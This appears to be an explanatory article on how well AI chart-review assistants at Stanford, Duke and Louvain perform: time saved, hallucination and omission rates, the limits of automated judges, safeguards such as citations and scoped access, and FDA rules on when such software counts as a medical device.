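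Shah and colleagues assume that each question to ChatEHR saves Stanford staff 10 minutes, which comes to about $2.2 million a year at 300 questions a day and $120 an hour. A typical case at Duke took less than 10 minutes even without AI. With Duke's saving of 3.6 minutes, the figure would be about $0.8 million. Some of Stanford's questions may replace much longer searches, but nobody measured how long those searches took.

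In another Stanford pilot, documentation time changed little. Software called MedAgentBrief drafted summaries of hospital stays each night for 11 doctors to review, and TechTarget reports that the pilot lasted 10 weeks. According to epocrates, five of seven doctors saved up to 2.9 minutes on their median documentation time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, but this is a before-and-after comparison in a small group, so the software may not have caused the drop.

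### How many mistakes do they make?

Stanford uses a second language model to check ChatEHR's summaries. The software splits a summary into short passages and, for each one, finds up to 200 similar passages in the patient's record. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checks whether the record supports the summary's claims. Across 719 summaries, it found an average of 0.73 claims per summary with no basis in the record (hallucinations) and 1.60 that contradicted it (inaccuracies). Half of the summaries had at most one such error. Most of the errors that staff reviewed by hand during the pilot involved the order of events, numbers, who had done something or the purpose of a care plan.

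This method treats the record as the truth. A summary stating that the invented patient takes a thiazide could pass because the medication table supports it, even if it is wrong. A true statement can also fail if it isn't in the record. One Brussels doctor reported that the assistant had made up the phrase "palliative care considered", but added that the team was considering it and hadn't written it down.

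The method also misses anything the summary leaves out, and omissions are a common complaint. In the MedAgentBrief pilot, missing information was the most frequent problem (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%) and made-up content (2%). The missing information included laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, doctors rated 75 of 208 summaries negatively, partly because of omissions caused by limits on how much text the model could read. The Louvain assistant missed pathology results because the hospital had not indexed them correctly in FHIR.

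Doctors who review AI-generated drafts don't catch every mistake. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot on 100 hospital admissions. Residents edited the AI-generated summaries less than the doctor-written ones, but senior doctors then found more errors in the AI-generated ones. A well-written draft may encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much.

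### When the automated judge is wrong

Duke also used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to check Scout's output with a similar method. It flagged 51 claims across 70 outputs as hallucinations or inaccuracies. Gao and colleagues then checked by hand all 187 claims about five of the patients. GPT-4.1 had flagged 17 of these, but the record supported 11 of the 17.

The judge made some of these mistakes because it failed to find evidence that Scout had correctly cited from the record. In others, it marked a correct statement as inaccurate when Scout had combined several facts in its own words, or flagged missing information that the question didn't call for.

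Two of the other six flagged claims were true but lacked a proper citation, so four of the 187 claims, or about 2%, were wrong. The errors included outdated facts that a newer document contradicted, which is the same mistake as reporting that the invented patient still takes her thiazide.

The judge missed no errors among the 170 claims it accepted, so it could still help decide which claims a person should check. But the sample is small and unusual, because these five outputs contained a third of all the flags.

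If the same share of Stanford's flags were false, its average would fall from 2.33 unsupported claims per summary to about 0.8. Stanford uses a different model to check the claims, so its true rate could be higher or lower than that. A hospital can't interpret such a rate until people have checked a sample of both the flagged and the accepted claims.

### Do patients benefit?

The three hospitals measured different things:

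| | ChatEHR | Louvain assistant | Scout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Satisfaction | A few ratings | A few ratings | A few ratings, plus workload in the trial |
| Time saved | Assumed | Not measured | Measured in the trial |
| Accuracy | Automated judge | Users' reports only | Blinded doctors and an automated judge |
| Patient outcomes | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

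Stanford came closest to measuring an effect on care. Besides the chat tool, it runs seven automations, which apply fixed instructions to many records. One identifies patients who may be suitable for hospice care, and clinicians agreed with 81% of the suggestions they reviewed. Of the patients they agreed on, 20% then received a referral to inpatient hospice care. These figures don't show whether doctors would have made the same referrals anyway or whether the patients were better off.

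Ardic (2026), a short review of clinical agents published in November, also finds relatively little evidence from studies that follow such systems in routine practice.

### Safeguards

The failures at these hospitals suggest several safeguards, but most of the evidence shows why they are needed, not how well they work.

An answer should come with a list of the sources the system searched and those it didn't. A doctor in Brussels noticed that the assistant seemed to read imaging reports but not pathology reports. Every user could have learned this from a message that the search had covered no pathology reports. The assistant does show which documents it retrieved, and users can choose the types of source. ChatEHR's instructions tell the model to explain that missing information may lie outside the data or period the doctor selected. Neither hospital tested whether users notice such warnings.

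Scout links each claim to the original entry and, for notes, displays the relevant passage. The Louvain assistant lists the documents behind an answer, but the doctor has to find the right sentence in them. Stanford plans to add links to exact locations in the record. Duke's trial supports Scout as a whole, but it didn't compare Scout with a version without links, so the links' contribution to the benefit is unknown. A link can also lead to a real but outdated entry.

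Dates can help with that problem. The Louvain assistant gives the model the recording date of each allergy, condition, medicine and immunisation, and the signature date of each document. Stanford's errors in the order of events and Duke's outdated facts show why the model needs these dates. But the model can't tell from a signature date which sentences the doctor copied from an older note.

A system should also have access only to the data it needs for the task. When a doctor opens the Louvain assistant, Epic issues a temporary digital key that depends on the doctor's role, the selected patient and the application's permissions. The assistant can't retrieve anything that the doctor isn't allowed to see. This limits the damage if the software makes a faulty request, though a key for one patient's record may still give access to far more data than a single question requires. Griot and colleagues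 describe this design but don't report any attempts to break it.

A hospital should keep a record of every tool call, including the query, the time and what came back. Without one, staff can't tell whether a model overlooked a pathology report or never received it. Stanford logs errors, response times and the types of data in each session. For its automations, it also periodically retrieves some of the same patients' data again and compares the results, which can reveal that a source has stopped working. Staff rerun an automation's test cases whenever its model changes. Shah and colleagues suggest also tracking how often users open the source documents, since they may stop checking them once they get used to the tool.

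### When software becomes a medical device

In the United States, some of these features also affect whether the law treats software as a medical device. The current guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It is dated January 29, according to Innolitics' transcript, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). It replaced a January 6 version, which, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), had replaced the 2022 guidance.

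The guidance is not legally binding, but it interprets a law that Congress passed in 2016. Under that law, decision-support software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
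3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The first condition treats an image differently from its report. The FDA counts a radiologist's report as medical information, so software that reads it and suggests follow-up options can stay outside the device rules if it meets the other conditions. If the same software also analyses the image to make findings or measurements, that function is a device, and the developer may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. Likewise, a laboratory potassium value in the record is medical information, but software that calculates it from an instrument's raw signal is a device.

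For the invented patient, the agent described earlier opened a chest X-ray that had no report yet and found a possible mass. A product that does this would fail the first condition, even if it otherwise only read text. An agent that waited for the radiologist's report could meet the condition. Developers therefore have a legal reason to leave images out, but their systems will then miss any findings the reports omit, such as the vertebral fractures that French radiologists often didn't mention.

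The FDA also says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the fourth condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. Software that advises on giving a confused patient concentrated saline immediately would probably fall into this group, but software that helps find out later why her sodium was low might not.

The guidance is more flexible about software that recommends a single option, and the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software identify the data behind a recommendation and point out missing or unexpected values. Listing the sources searched and linking to the original entries would help meet that condition, but not any other condition the software fails. Software that gives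 such recommendations directly to patients is a device.

A product that reads only text can count as a medical device in some countries. Griot and colleagues declared the Louvain assistant a class IIa medical device in Belgium, under European rules for devices that hospitals develop for their own use.
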